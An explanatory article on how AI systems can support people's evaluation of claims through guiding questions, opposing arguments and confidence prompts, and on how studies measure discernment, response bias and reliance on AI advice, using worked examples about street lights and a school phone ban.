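# How AI can help people evaluate claims by questioning, challenging and prompting reflection

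## The main ways an AI can support a person's judgement

An AI system can help a person evaluate a claim in two broad ways. It can give a verdict, saying directly that the claim is true, false or unsupported. Or it can leave the verdict to the person and help them reach it by asking what the evidence is, arguing the other side, asking how sure they feel, or suggesting something to check. Each such contribution to a conversation is called a dialogue move. Tutoring software made moves like these long before chatbots existed, but its developers usually had to write the questions for each topic in advance. A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can write a question about any claim a user pastes in.

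The designers of these systems borrow heavily from older ideas about teaching and thinking, above all Socratic questioning, scaffolding and metacognition.

### Socratic questioning, ancient and modern

Socrates left no writings, and most of what people know of his method comes from the early dialogues of his follower Plato. Scholars call the method elenchus, Greek for "putting to the test" or "refutation". The philosopher John Cooper sets out its steps in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998). Socrates' partner states a thesis he claims to know. Socrates asks him to clarify it and draws out his opinions on related matters. Socrates then argues that the thesis contradicts those opinions, and the partner sees no way to deny it. The rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Shorter Ethical Works*, are that the partner must answer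 every question according to his own beliefs and that he, not any audience, judges the outcome.

In Plato's *Laches* (English text, Perseus Digital Library), Socrates asks Laches, an Athenian general, what courage is. Laches eventually proposes "a certain endurance of the soul". He then agrees that courage is noble and that foolish endurance is harmful and so not noble, which leaves only wise endurance. Socrates next describes a soldier who holds out because he has worked out that help is coming and that he has the stronger force and the better ground, and another who stands against him with none of those advantages. Laches thinks the second man is braver, but agrees that his endurance is more foolish. His answers now imply that foolish endurance, which he had just ruled out, is courage. Laches later complains that he has a conception of courage in his mind but cannot put it into words.

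Socrates supplied no evidence about courage. He used only premises Laches accepted, which makes the result uncomfortable for Laches but also means it proves less than it seems to. As Cooper points out, a contradiction shows that at least one of a person's statements is false without showing which one. Laches could have kept his definition and taken back what he said about the two soldiers. Scholars still disagree about what the method can establish. Hugh Benson holds that it may only show that the person questioned is confused, while Gregory Vlastos argued that a belief that survives many such tests earns some support. The method also can't expose false beliefs about the world if they are consistent with each other.

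In classrooms, "Socratic" has come to have a broader meaning. *Using Socratic Questioning*, from SERC, a science-education centre at Carleton College in Minnesota, uses it for teaching in which the instructor poses thoughtful questions to help students learn. This definition doesn't require the student to hold a thesis or end up in a contradiction. In SERC's *How to Use the Socratic Method in the Classroom* (2006), the teacher prepares better questions than a novice would think of, and students should feel challenged yet comfortable.

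Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, describes a Socratic method closer to Plato's. In a talk reported in Stanford News Service's *Scholar discusses educational benefits of Socratic method*, he said that the Socratic teacher probes students' core beliefs without trying to convince them of a particular view. He wanted "productive discomfort" and contrasted this with the law professor in the film *The Paper Chase*, who terrifies students by questioning them at random and calls that the Socratic method.

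A language model that asks questions about a claim could usually give a verdict if asked, and its questions may be biased towards that verdict. A similar problem arises with Socrates, who insists that he has no wisdom yet often acts as if he does. *Confusion About the Socratic Method* (1998) centres on this tension.

### Scaffolding and metacognition

A question helps only if the person can do something with it. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" for help that lets a child or novice do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". Its example was a tutor helping a young child with a wooden pyramid puzzle. Educators have since used the word for almost any support for learning, and Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, returned to the original paper to recover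 what made the concept distinctive.

The tutor must work out what the learner can currently do, give the right amount of help, watch what happens and adjust. The tutor must also do less as the learner improves, which educators have called fading since the late 1980s. Pea argues that support without fading is something different, which he calls distributed intelligence, where the person and the tool can do the task together and nobody expects the person to do it alone. He does not object to this, since much modern work would be impossible without computers. But by this definition, an AI that never stops supplying the right question about every headline is distributed intelligence, even if it looks like teaching.

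In *The Why?* (2021), the text of a 2002 lecture, Wood lists what a tutor does: finds a task that is hard but manageable, draws attention to a feature the learner has overlooked, removes distractions, reduces the number of choices, gives reminders, keeps the learner going, and models the solution. He calls holding back "a fundamental problem in teaching", because a tutor who suggests a step feels an urge to carry it out. He describes a six-year-old girl helping a boy to count money. When the boy treats a ten-pence coin as one, she picks it up, tells him it is ten, and slowly counts on through the pennies. Later, she lets him count for himself.

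Holding back does not work for every learner. Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024), in *AI as Extraherics*, note that, according to the 1976 paper, learners must be able to recognise a solution before they can produce one. Someone who does not see why a small sample is a problem will not raise that objection unaided, however long the tutor waits.

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. The developmental psychologist John Flavell set out the standard version of the idea in a 1979 paper. Yatani and colleagues divide it into knowledge (awareness of how one learns, and of one's strengths and weaknesses) and regulation (planning, monitoring and checking one's own work). Flavell also described metacognitive experiences, such as the sudden feeling of not having understood what somebody just said. Wood describes a similar feeling, a learner's sense that there is more to know, without yet knowing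 what it is. People who feel no such unease when they read a misleading claim have no reason to stop and think, but a prompt from outside can give them one.

### Five dialogue moves

Suppose a headline reports that burglaries in a town rose 50% after the council switched off the street lights at midnight. The count went from 10 to 15.

The arithmetic is right, but the suggestion that darkness caused the rise is doubtful for two reasons. The first is that the rise could be due to chance. If nothing about the town changed, the two periods are equally long and burglaries happen independently of each other, then each of the 25 burglaries is as likely to fall in one period as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that 15 or more fall in the second period is then about 21%. If the count had gone from 1,000 to 1,500, the percentage rise would be the same, but chance could not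 plausibly explain it. If burglaries come in runs, because one thief works a whole street, small counts vary even more than the coin model suggests.

The headline also gives no figures for comparison from nearby towns that kept their lights on, and no times of day for the burglaries. If most of the burglaries happened in the afternoon, the lights had little effect on them.

Switching the lights off may still have been harmful, since a real increase of half would produce the same numbers. A careful reader therefore remains unsure about the cause. Merely learning to dismiss headlines does not improve discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

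The table sets out five moves an AI could make with this reader.

| Dialogue move | In the street-light case | What the AI must know | What the person must do | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | "How many burglaries does the 50% stand for?" | Where the argument for the claim is weakest | Find the answer and work out what follows from it | A missing premise or a faulty inference |
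| Metacognitive prompt | "What are you assuming here, and what have you not checked?" | Little about the claim; when a pause is worth the interruption | Search their own reasoning for the gap | Acting on a first impression |
| Opposing argument | "Chance alone could take a count from 10 to 15." | The person's present view and the best honest case against it | Answer the objection or give ground | Looking for reasons on one side only |
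| Confidence elicitation | "From 0 to 100, how sure are you that the dark caused the rise?" | Nothing in order to ask; the right answer in order to score the reply | Turn a feeling into a number | Being more or less sure than the evidence warrants |
| Staged help with evidence | A hint, then the two counts, then figures for earlier years, each only if the reader needs it | The evidence, and what the person can already do | Use each piece before asking for the next | Lack of a fact or a skill |

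A guiding question asks about a specific claim or argument and directs the person to a premise, a piece of evidence or an inference. The AI does most of the analysis. It must already have identified the small base as the weak point before it can ask what number lies behind the percentage. The reader only has to look up the two counts and see why they matter. A follow-up question about nearby towns would direct the reader to the missing comparison. A badly chosen question, such as which councillor proposed the switch-off, takes just as long to answer but doesn't help the reader evaluate the claim.

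Metacognitive prompts reverse that division of labour by asking people to examine their own thinking. An AI could use the same prompt for any newspaper headline. Readers who already know that small counts fluctuate a lot may remember it once they stop to think, but those who never learned it will review their reasoning and find nothing wrong.

An AI can play devil's advocate by arguing against a reader's current opinion, whatever its own view, so its arguments depend on what the reader thinks. If a reader blames the darkness, the AI raises the role of chance and the missing comparison. For a reader who dismisses the story, it points out that 25 burglaries are far too few to rule out a real effect. The risk is that the AI argues just as readily against people who are right, and a fluent enough objection could talk them out of a sound view.

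An AI can also make the simpler request that people rate their confidence in a claim. The purpose is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Measuring it takes many ratings, because good calibration means that about 80% of the claims a person rates at 80% turn out to be true. A single rating can still help immediately, because a reader who writes down 90% and then struggles to justify it has noticed a gap between their confidence and their reasons. In the street-light case, the true cause may never be known, so the AI could ask for a rating without ever scoring it.

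Staged help is scaffolding in the sense used by Wood and his colleagues, with the AI providing evidence in steps as the reader needs it. The AI might begin by asking which figures the reader would want to see. If the reader is stuck, it suggests looking for the numbers behind the percentage. If that fails, it gives the two counts, and then the counts for earlier years. If those are 14, 9 and 13, a count of 15 looks ordinary. The reader draws the conclusion, and the AI starts with less help on the next headline. An ordinary fact-check might contain the same evidence, but it presents more of it at once and states the conclusion for the reader.

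These methods combine in practice. An AI can use a guiding question as the first step of staged help, and it can ask people to rate their confidence before and after they see an opposing argument.

Yatani and colleagues reviewed 50 papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found eight strategies: suggesting, explaining, nudging, debating, questioning, scaffolding, simulating and demonstrating. Their list sorts systems by what the AI does, while the table above also sorts them by what has gone wrong in the person's reasoning. Their list includes explaining, which can come close to giving a verdict. All the prototypes they reviewed for checking misinformation used explaining or debating, and none relied on questions. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) lists 23 "modes of interaction", including argumentation, hypothesis testing and debiasing,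 though many of the 23 concern planning and decisions more than claims.

### Asking or telling

Some advocates of AI that asks questions start from claims that can't be judged simply true or false. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) describes a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and received a summary of the general consensus. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that such an answer can't be adequately described as "correct" or "incorrect". A trained historian would ask who constructed the account, from what sources, and how other accounts differ. Most readers lack that training, yet their work increasingly consists of judging and assembling material produced by AI. Sarkar therefore wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that criticises the user's work, offers counterarguments and asks where the reasoning is weak.

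Yatani and colleagues worry more about people's skills. They fear that people will accept an AI's answer when it is wrong, which they call overreliance, and that people who hand over their thinking will lose the ability to do it. They propose "extraheric AI" (from the Latin *extraho*, to draw forth), which poses questions or offers other perspectives instead of giving direct answers. They explain how it would work using the psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory, which distinguishes three kinds of mental effort. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load from poor presentation, and germane load from building the mental frameworks that let a person handle similar material later. Most AI tools try to reduce intrinsic and extraneous load, whereas extraheric AI is meant to increase germane load. In the street-light case, the effort of working out why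 10 to 15 is weak evidence would be germane load, and the reader might apply the lesson to the next alarming percentage.

Koon's argument would hold even if the AI were never wrong. He expects faster change, the limits of human brains and the improving performance of opaque systems to push people towards deferring to AI on decisions of every sort. He wants tools to be "pre-conclusive", meaning that the AI contributes while the person is still reasoning, and the person draws the conclusion. This is his alternative to "recommend and defend", where the system announces an answer and then justifies it. For example, he suggests having a chatbot check an article for fallacies and bias. He thinks this avoids disputes about sources because the tool does not tell anyone what is true. That seems to overstate the tool's neutrality, since a reader who learns that an article makes a hasty generalisation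 has a fairly clear idea of what to conclude.

Sarkar and Yatani and colleagues, who argue for AI that questions people, concede some points in favour of AI that gives answers directly. Sarkar grants that constant criticism would frustrate users. Yatani and colleagues expect questioning to add mental burden, at least at first, and note that people may be less willing to keep using a system that gives no direct help. People who read dozens of headlines in one sitting will not answer several questions about each.

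Defenders of direct teaching go further and deny that the extra effort helps people learn. Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark made the best-known case for this view in 2006, starting from the same theory of mental load that Yatani and colleagues use. They argued that novices have few frameworks to draw on, so searching for an answer fills their limited working memory and leaves little room for learning. Novices therefore do better with a full explanation first and practice afterwards. For the street-light headline, the short explanation is that chance alone produces a split like this about one time in five, and that nobody has compared the town with its neighbours. A reader new to the idea would learn it sooner from that explanation than from a series of questions.

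Questioning also suits some kinds of claim better than others. When an audience member asked whether the Socratic method suits science and engineering courses, Reich said it works best for showing complexity and uncertainty, and less well for eliciting facts. Whether the count was 15 is a question of fact, so if an AI has the figure, making the reader guess it doesn't help.

Socrates accepted that it can be right to defer to an expert. In the *Crito*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend urges him to escape from prison before his execution because of what people will think. Socrates replies that on right and wrong he would accept only an expert's authority, as a patient accepts a doctor's on the body. He knows of no such expert, so he reasons the matter through himself. By that standard, an AI should tell a person the answer when it really is an expert on the claim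 and the person has good grounds for thinking so.

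## How to tell better reasoning from a changed answer

Experiments can test whether people judge claims better when an AI asks them questions than when it gives them answers. In most of these experiments, people rate a set of claims, some people have an AI's help, and the researchers compare how many claims each group gets right. A higher score among people who used the AI has at least three possible explanations. They may have reasoned better. They may have copied an AI that was usually right. Or they may have become more suspicious of every claim, which raises the score if most of the claims in the test are false.

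Efforts to fight misinformation can produce this kind of suspicion. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments on fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants held fewer false beliefs afterwards, but they were also more sceptical.

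### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reader's ability to tell true claims from false ones and their general readiness to accept claims. It assumes that readers find some claims more plausible than others, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that readers accept any claim whose plausibility passes a certain threshold. Readers can therefore accept fewer false claims either by getting better at telling true from false or by raising the threshold.

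Researchers estimate both from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims they accept. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who accepts true and false claims equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. Response bias, c, is negative for someone who leans towards accepting claims, positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them, and zero for someone who leans neither way.

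Suppose a person judges 100 true and 100 false claims. An AI then asks what they have not checked, and they judge the claims again.

| | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 70 | 54 |
| False claims accepted | 40 | 25 |
| False claims rejected | 60 | 75 |
| Accuracy over all 200 | 65% | 64.5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.778 | 0.775 |
| Response bias, c | −0.14 | 0.29 |

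After the prompt, the person rejected 75% of false claims, up from 60%, but also rejected 16 more true claims. Before the prompt, z(0.70) for true claims accepted is about 0.52 and z(0.40) for false claims accepted is about −0.25. Both values fall by almost the same amount afterwards, so the gap between them hardly changes. The person has raised the threshold for accepting a claim and is no better at telling true from false. A researcher who tested only false claims would miss this and conclude that the prompt worked.

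This change would do harm outside the laboratory, because most of the news people see is true. If 95 of every 100 claims were true, the same person's accuracy would fall from about 70% to 55%.

A stricter threshold can be sensible when believing a falsehood would be harmful, and it can accompany better reasoning. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies with 11,561 participants, found that people who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false and also more inclined to call news false. A prompt that makes people more analytical might have both effects, so researchers need to measure d′ as well as c to tell whether reasoning improved.

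Real changes in d′ are often small. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, the median d′ was 0.25 for people who got no tips and 0.40 for people who got specific tips. A reader with no bias toward accepting or rejecting items would accept 55% of real items and 45% of fake ones at a d′ of 0.25, and 58% of real items and 42% of fake ones at 0.40.

Short tests can't measure such differences well for any one person. The test in *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* had only two false items, so a participant's score on false news could only be 0, 50 or 100%. That study also counted spotting a false item as the hit, which reverses the sign of c, so its value of −0.23 means people leaned towards calling news false.

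### The dispute over scoring

Misinformation researchers disagree about how to turn ratings into a score. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) objected to studies that show people only false items. Such studies can't distinguish careful readers from readers who distrust all news, and they don't count the harm of disbelieving true news. For example, someone who rejects accurate reports that a vaccine works may end up believing that it doesn't.

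Guay and colleagues recommended showing people a mix of true and false items and making discernment the main outcome. They calculate it as the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones. Researchers should also look at each average separately, because discernment can improve even when people believe less of everything, as long as their belief in the false items falls more. The subtraction gives true and false items equal weight, so researchers who think one kind of error is worse should say so before the experiment and adjust the weights.

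Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, agreed about the mix of items but rejected subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true items. They modelled readers who rate news from 1 to 7 and whose ability to tell true from false is fixed. When these readers use the whole scale, the difference between the two averages is 0.997. When they mostly give 1s and 7s, it is 2.180. An AI could therefore double people's discernment scores just by making their ratings more extreme.

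Their preferred measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. For each point on the rating scale, the researcher plots the share of true items rated at least that high against the same share for false items, then measures the area under the resulting curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so the AUC varied by just 0.019 across the three patterns of scale use that Higham and colleagues modelled. Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't assume that impressions of plausibility follow bell curves.

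The choice of score can change a finding. Bad News is an online game meant to prepare players to recognise fake news. Its researchers had reported that after playing, people rated all news as less reliable, but fake news especially so. This counts as better discernment if you subtract the average rating for fake news from the average for real news. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data from one of these experiments using AUC, which measures how well ratings separate real from fake news. Players had clearly become stricter, but the AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference well within chance.

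Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, proposed a third measure, myside bias, which is the tendency to set a lower threshold for claims that fit one's existing beliefs. To measure it, researchers use true and false claims that suit each side, and subtract c for the agreeable claims from c for the disagreeable ones. Gawronski and colleagues also proposed reversing the order of analysis that Guay and colleagues had recommended, by first checking whether people accept fewer false claims and then whether sensitivity, the threshold or myside bias had changed. In their view, no intervention should lower sensitivity, but some people already tell true from false quite well and need help only with claims that favor their own side. An AI that argues against them might reduce that bias without changing d′.

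Even with better scoring, studies disagree about whether such training works. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. One of the team, Sander van der Linden, also co-wrote early studies of Bad News. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found nearly the opposite: inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious without improving discrimination, while paying them for correct answers did improve it. The two analyses cover different mixes of interventions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither examined conversations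 with an AI, but both show why a study of such conversations needs to report discrimination and bias separately.

### Appropriate reliance

These measures can show whether someone is suspicious of claims in general, but not whether they are copying the AI's answers. Someone who always agrees with an accurate AI will have a high d′ even if they never think about the claims.

Researchers can detect copying only if they know what the person believed before seeing the AI's answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore had people answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. They set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. For a true-or-false claim, that leaves four cases.

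| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person stays with their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong, person right at first | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Reliance is appropriate to the extent that people switch when the AI is right and stay when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measure this with two rates:

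Relative AI reliance = times the person switched ÷ all cases in the top row

Relative self-reliance = times the person stayed ÷ all cases in the bottom row

Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Someone who ignores it scores 0 and 1.

In their experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had reduced under-reliance without simply making people more compliant.

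That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The rise was of borderline statistical significance, and a study of this size could have missed a small fall. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern and interpreted it more cautiously. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers warned against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

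*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also criticizes the definition itself for judging each choice by how it turned out. If an AI is right nine times in ten and a person can't spot the exceptions, following it every time may be the best policy, yet the definition counts each wrong answer they follow as overreliance. The paper defines reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It then distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

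Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 claims, and the AI is right about 70 of them and the person about the other 30. If the person follows the AI on 70 claims chosen at random, they will get about 58 right, 49 where they followed it and 9 where they did not. A perfect judge would also follow the AI on 70 claims, but would choose the 70 it was right about. Encouraging this person to be more or less sceptical of the AI would not help them tell which claims those are.

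### The deference baseline

The person in that example would have got 70 right by always agreeing with the AI. This score is the deference baseline. People who score below it may have improved on their earlier answers, but they would have done better still by deferring to the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made this kind of comparison across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). This second comparison matches the deference baseline only in experiments where the AI did better than people, and there the combination fell further behind (g = −0.54). Where people did better than the AI, the combination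 beat both (g = 0.46).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone (deference baseline) | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised accuracy by 14 points, but copying its answers would have raised it by 18. Copying alone can't explain the bird result, so people must have chosen fairly well when to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If so, people will add less as AI systems improve, unless the help also makes them better at judging when to trust the AI.

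Newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included that test, so most of these experiments can't show whether people would have done better by copying the AI's answer. Results also varied widely between studies, and the averages are a poor guide to the effect of any one kind of help.

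The baseline depends on which items the researchers choose. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI was normally 86% accurate, but they picked reviews so that it was right exactly half the time. People who saw the highlighting finished at 56%, above the baseline of 50%. On an ordinary mix of reviews, people would have scored about 86% by copying the AI.

An AI that only asks questions offers no answer to copy. Researchers can still record the answers it would have given and compare their accuracy with that of people's answers. But if people score lower than the AI, that would not show that the questions failed to help, since people might have reasoned better than before and still know less than the AI.

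### Ranking the outcome measures

The table ranks the outcomes that studies report from the weakest evidence of better reasoning to the strongest.

| Outcome | What could produce it without better reasoning |
|---|---|
| People report that the AI made them think | Politeness, or effort that led nowhere |
| People reject more false claims | General suspicion, or copying |
| Accuracy or d′ rises while the AI is present | Copying |
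| People reject the AI's wrong answers and accept its right ones | Knowledge they already had |
| d′ rises on new claims without the AI | Facts or superficial cues remembered from the session |
| The gain on new claims lasts for weeks | Other learning in the meantime, if there is no control group |
| People also give sound reasons for their judgements of new claims | Phrases borrowed from the AI |

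Self-reports come last because people are often inaccurate even about simpler things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers about trusting and relying on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An improvement in their own reasoning is much harder for people to notice than whether they followed advice. Someone who answered three questions about the street lights and then drew the wrong conclusion could truthfully say that the AI had made them think. Confidence ratings are more useful because researchers can check them against the right answers to measure calibration, for instance with the Brier score.

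The most direct way to test whether people are copying the AI is to include cases where it is wrong, since anyone who copies will do badly on them. But someone who distrusts the AI on principle will do well on these cases, so the test also needs cases where the AI is right. Because a good AI makes few errors, researchers often add more. People who notice the added errors may become warier than they would be in ordinary use, and these errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Even a well-designed test shows only that people can resist bad advice, not that they have learned anything.

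Testing people on new claims without the AI's help rules out copying. This is the test for unassisted transfer, and a later section describes its use with Althea, a claim-checking assistant. Suppose a reader has learned from the street-light headline that a rise from 10 to 15 is weak evidence. A good test would include one headline about drownings rising from 4 to 7 and another about drownings rising from 4,000 to 7,000. Both are rises of 75%. A reader who understood the lesson will be much less willing to dismiss the second as chance, while one who only learned to distrust percentages will doubt both equally. If people fail this test, the AI may still have helped them with the original claim.

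A delayed test shows whether a gain lasts. The delay can be short, as in *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, which measured d′ and c after five days. A delayed test needs both measures because people can become stricter as well as better at discrimination, as they had after three to four weeks in the analysis of 30 experiments described above. Some participants don't return for delayed tests, and those who do may be the ones who found the training most useful. Average performance with an AI can't replace these tests, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages do not establish how working with AI affects learning or lasting skill.

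None of these scores shows why someone reached an answer. Two readers might both doubt the street-light headline, one because "newspapers always exaggerate" and the other because 15 burglaries are not many more than 10. Researchers can tell these readers apart by asking for written reasons and having raters score the reasons without knowing who had the AI's help. This identifies right answers that people reached by luck or suspicion. But it favours people who write well, and a reader may invent a reason after deciding or repeat one the AI supplied. Asking for reasons about new claims makes repetition harder, because the reader has to work out whether the AI's earlier point applies.

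## Guiding questions compared with explanations and verdicts

A guiding question prompts people to give reasons while they are still deciding, whereas researchers ask for reasons after a judgement to find out how people reached it. Someone who looks for a reason before deciding and can't find one may change their mind. An explanation gives people the reason, so they don't have to look for one. The evidence that the extra work of answering questions makes people better judges is mixed, and some of it comes from classrooms, where the material was already true.

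### How a guiding question works

Suppose a newspaper reports that a school's exam results rose the summer after it banned phones, and concludes that phone bans raise grades. The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that nothing else would have raised the results that year. An AI could explain the problem by stating this premise and saying why it is doubtful. Or it could ask a guiding question, such as "What else changed at the school between the two exams?" To ask this, the AI still has to find the missing premise, but it leaves the reader to work out what is wrong.

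The reader now has to think of another possible cause, such as a new head teacher, an easier exam paper or a stronger year group. Any of these could have raised the results without the ban, and a reader who thinks of one can see that the article didn't rule it out. A reader who can't think of any may at least notice that they know very little about the school, which is also a reason to be less sure. In both cases, the reader finds the gap in the argument by trying to answer the question.

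The process can fail at any point. The AI may ask about a premise that doesn't matter. The reader may know too little about schools to answer, or may say "a new head teacher" without seeing that this weakens the argument. If the article had compared the school with similar ones that kept phones, a question that sounds like a criticism could make the reader doubt a sound claim.

Teachers often sort Socratic questions into types, following a list by the philosopher Richard Paul. The table applies five of these types to the phone ban.

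| Type | Example | What the reader might realise |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "Does 'results rose' mean the average mark or the share of pupils who passed?" | The pass rate can rise while the average mark falls |
| Assumption | "Would the results have stayed the same without the ban?" | The article takes this for granted |
| Evidence | "How many pupils sat the exam each year?" | In a small year group, a few strong pupils can raise the average |
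| Alternative | "What else changed at the school that year?" | Something other than the ban could explain the rise |
| Implication | "If bans raise grades, what should have happened at other schools that banned phones?" | The claim makes a prediction that someone can check |

Questions about clarification and evidence often call for facts that an AI might as well supply, such as the burglary count in the street-light case. The other three kinds require an inference, and readers could plausibly learn something by making it themselves. Implication questions are the closest to how Socrates questioned Laches, since they involve drawing a further consequence from a claim and testing the claim against it.

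The wording of a question also determines how much the reader has to do. The reader has to think of possible answers to "What else changed?", whereas "Could the new head teacher explain the rise?" supplies a rival explanation and needs only a yes or no. A question this narrow is close to being an explanation, and it can mislead if it suggests the wrong one. A later section on leading questions discusses this problem.

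### Self-explanation and tutoring

The idea that people learn more by producing a missing link than by reading it comes largely from research on self-explanation, or explaining material to oneself while studying it. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues gave American eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14) a passage about the human circulatory system. They prompted 14 students to explain each sentence as they read it, and had another ten read the passage twice. The students who explained the sentences learned more, and those who produced the most explanations understood the system best. The second finding is weaker evidence for the method, because students who explain a lot may be more able to start with.

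Kiran Bisra and colleagues pooled 69 comparisons in 2018 and found that learners prompted to explain the material did better than other learners by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. This puts the average prompted learner ahead of about 71% of the others. But many of the others studied the material without any extra explanation. The result therefore shows that explaining the material works better than only studying it, but is weaker evidence that prompting learners to explain works better than giving them an explanation. Bisra and colleagues also recommended research on computer-generated prompts, which language models can now produce.

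Experiments on tutoring compare asking with telling more directly. In 2001, Chi and colleagues again studied students learning about the circulatory system, this time instructing tutors to prompt them instead of explaining and giving feedback. The students learned about as much as those whose tutors had taught normally. Supporters of either method can cite this result, because students didn't need the explanations but learned no more from the prompts. In the same year, Carolyn Rosé and colleagues compared Socratic and didactic tutoring in basic electricity. Their results leaned towards the Socratic style, but the study had few students.

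Kurt VanLehn and colleagues ran a more thorough test in 2007, with seven physics experiments in which they matched the content of tutorial dialogue and written text. Dialogue was clearly better than reading when beginners studied material written for more advanced students, but it had no reliable advantage when the material suited the students' level. One interpretation is that a tutor helps people with gaps in a text that they can't fill themselves, and that a text written for its readers has few such gaps. If so, an AI's questions should be judged against the best explanation the same AI could write for that reader, which is a much harder standard than no help.

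Judging a claim also differs from studying a textbook. The passage about the heart was correct, so students who tried to make sense of it were likely to reach a true conclusion, but a news claim may be false. In a 1991 review of experiments on explanation and confidence, the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that people who explain why something might be true become more confident that it is. "Why might a phone ban raise grades?" is a good prompt for self-explanation, but it would probably leave the reader more convinced by a weak article. To help with a doubtful claim, a question has to prompt the reader to look for what might be wrong with it.

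### Questions about flawed arguments

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested whether questions from an AI help people judge arguments about divisive social issues. Their 204 participants decided whether statements were logically valid, meaning whether the reason given supports the conclusion. One group had no help. A second group saw the AI's assessment and the grounds for it, called a causal explanation. For a third group, the AI turned the information behind its classification into a question, called AI-framed questioning. The AI classified every statement correctly.

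According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, participants who received questions recognised logically flawed statements significantly more often than either of the other groups. They were also keener to check other sources before making up their minds.

Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for one of the statements, which cited a player who stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike as evidence that violent video games cause aggression. Half of the participants accepted the argument as it stood. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, 70% spotted the faulty generalisation. The gain of 20 percentage points is large, but the magazine chose this one example to illustrate the finding, so it is likely to be a favourable one.

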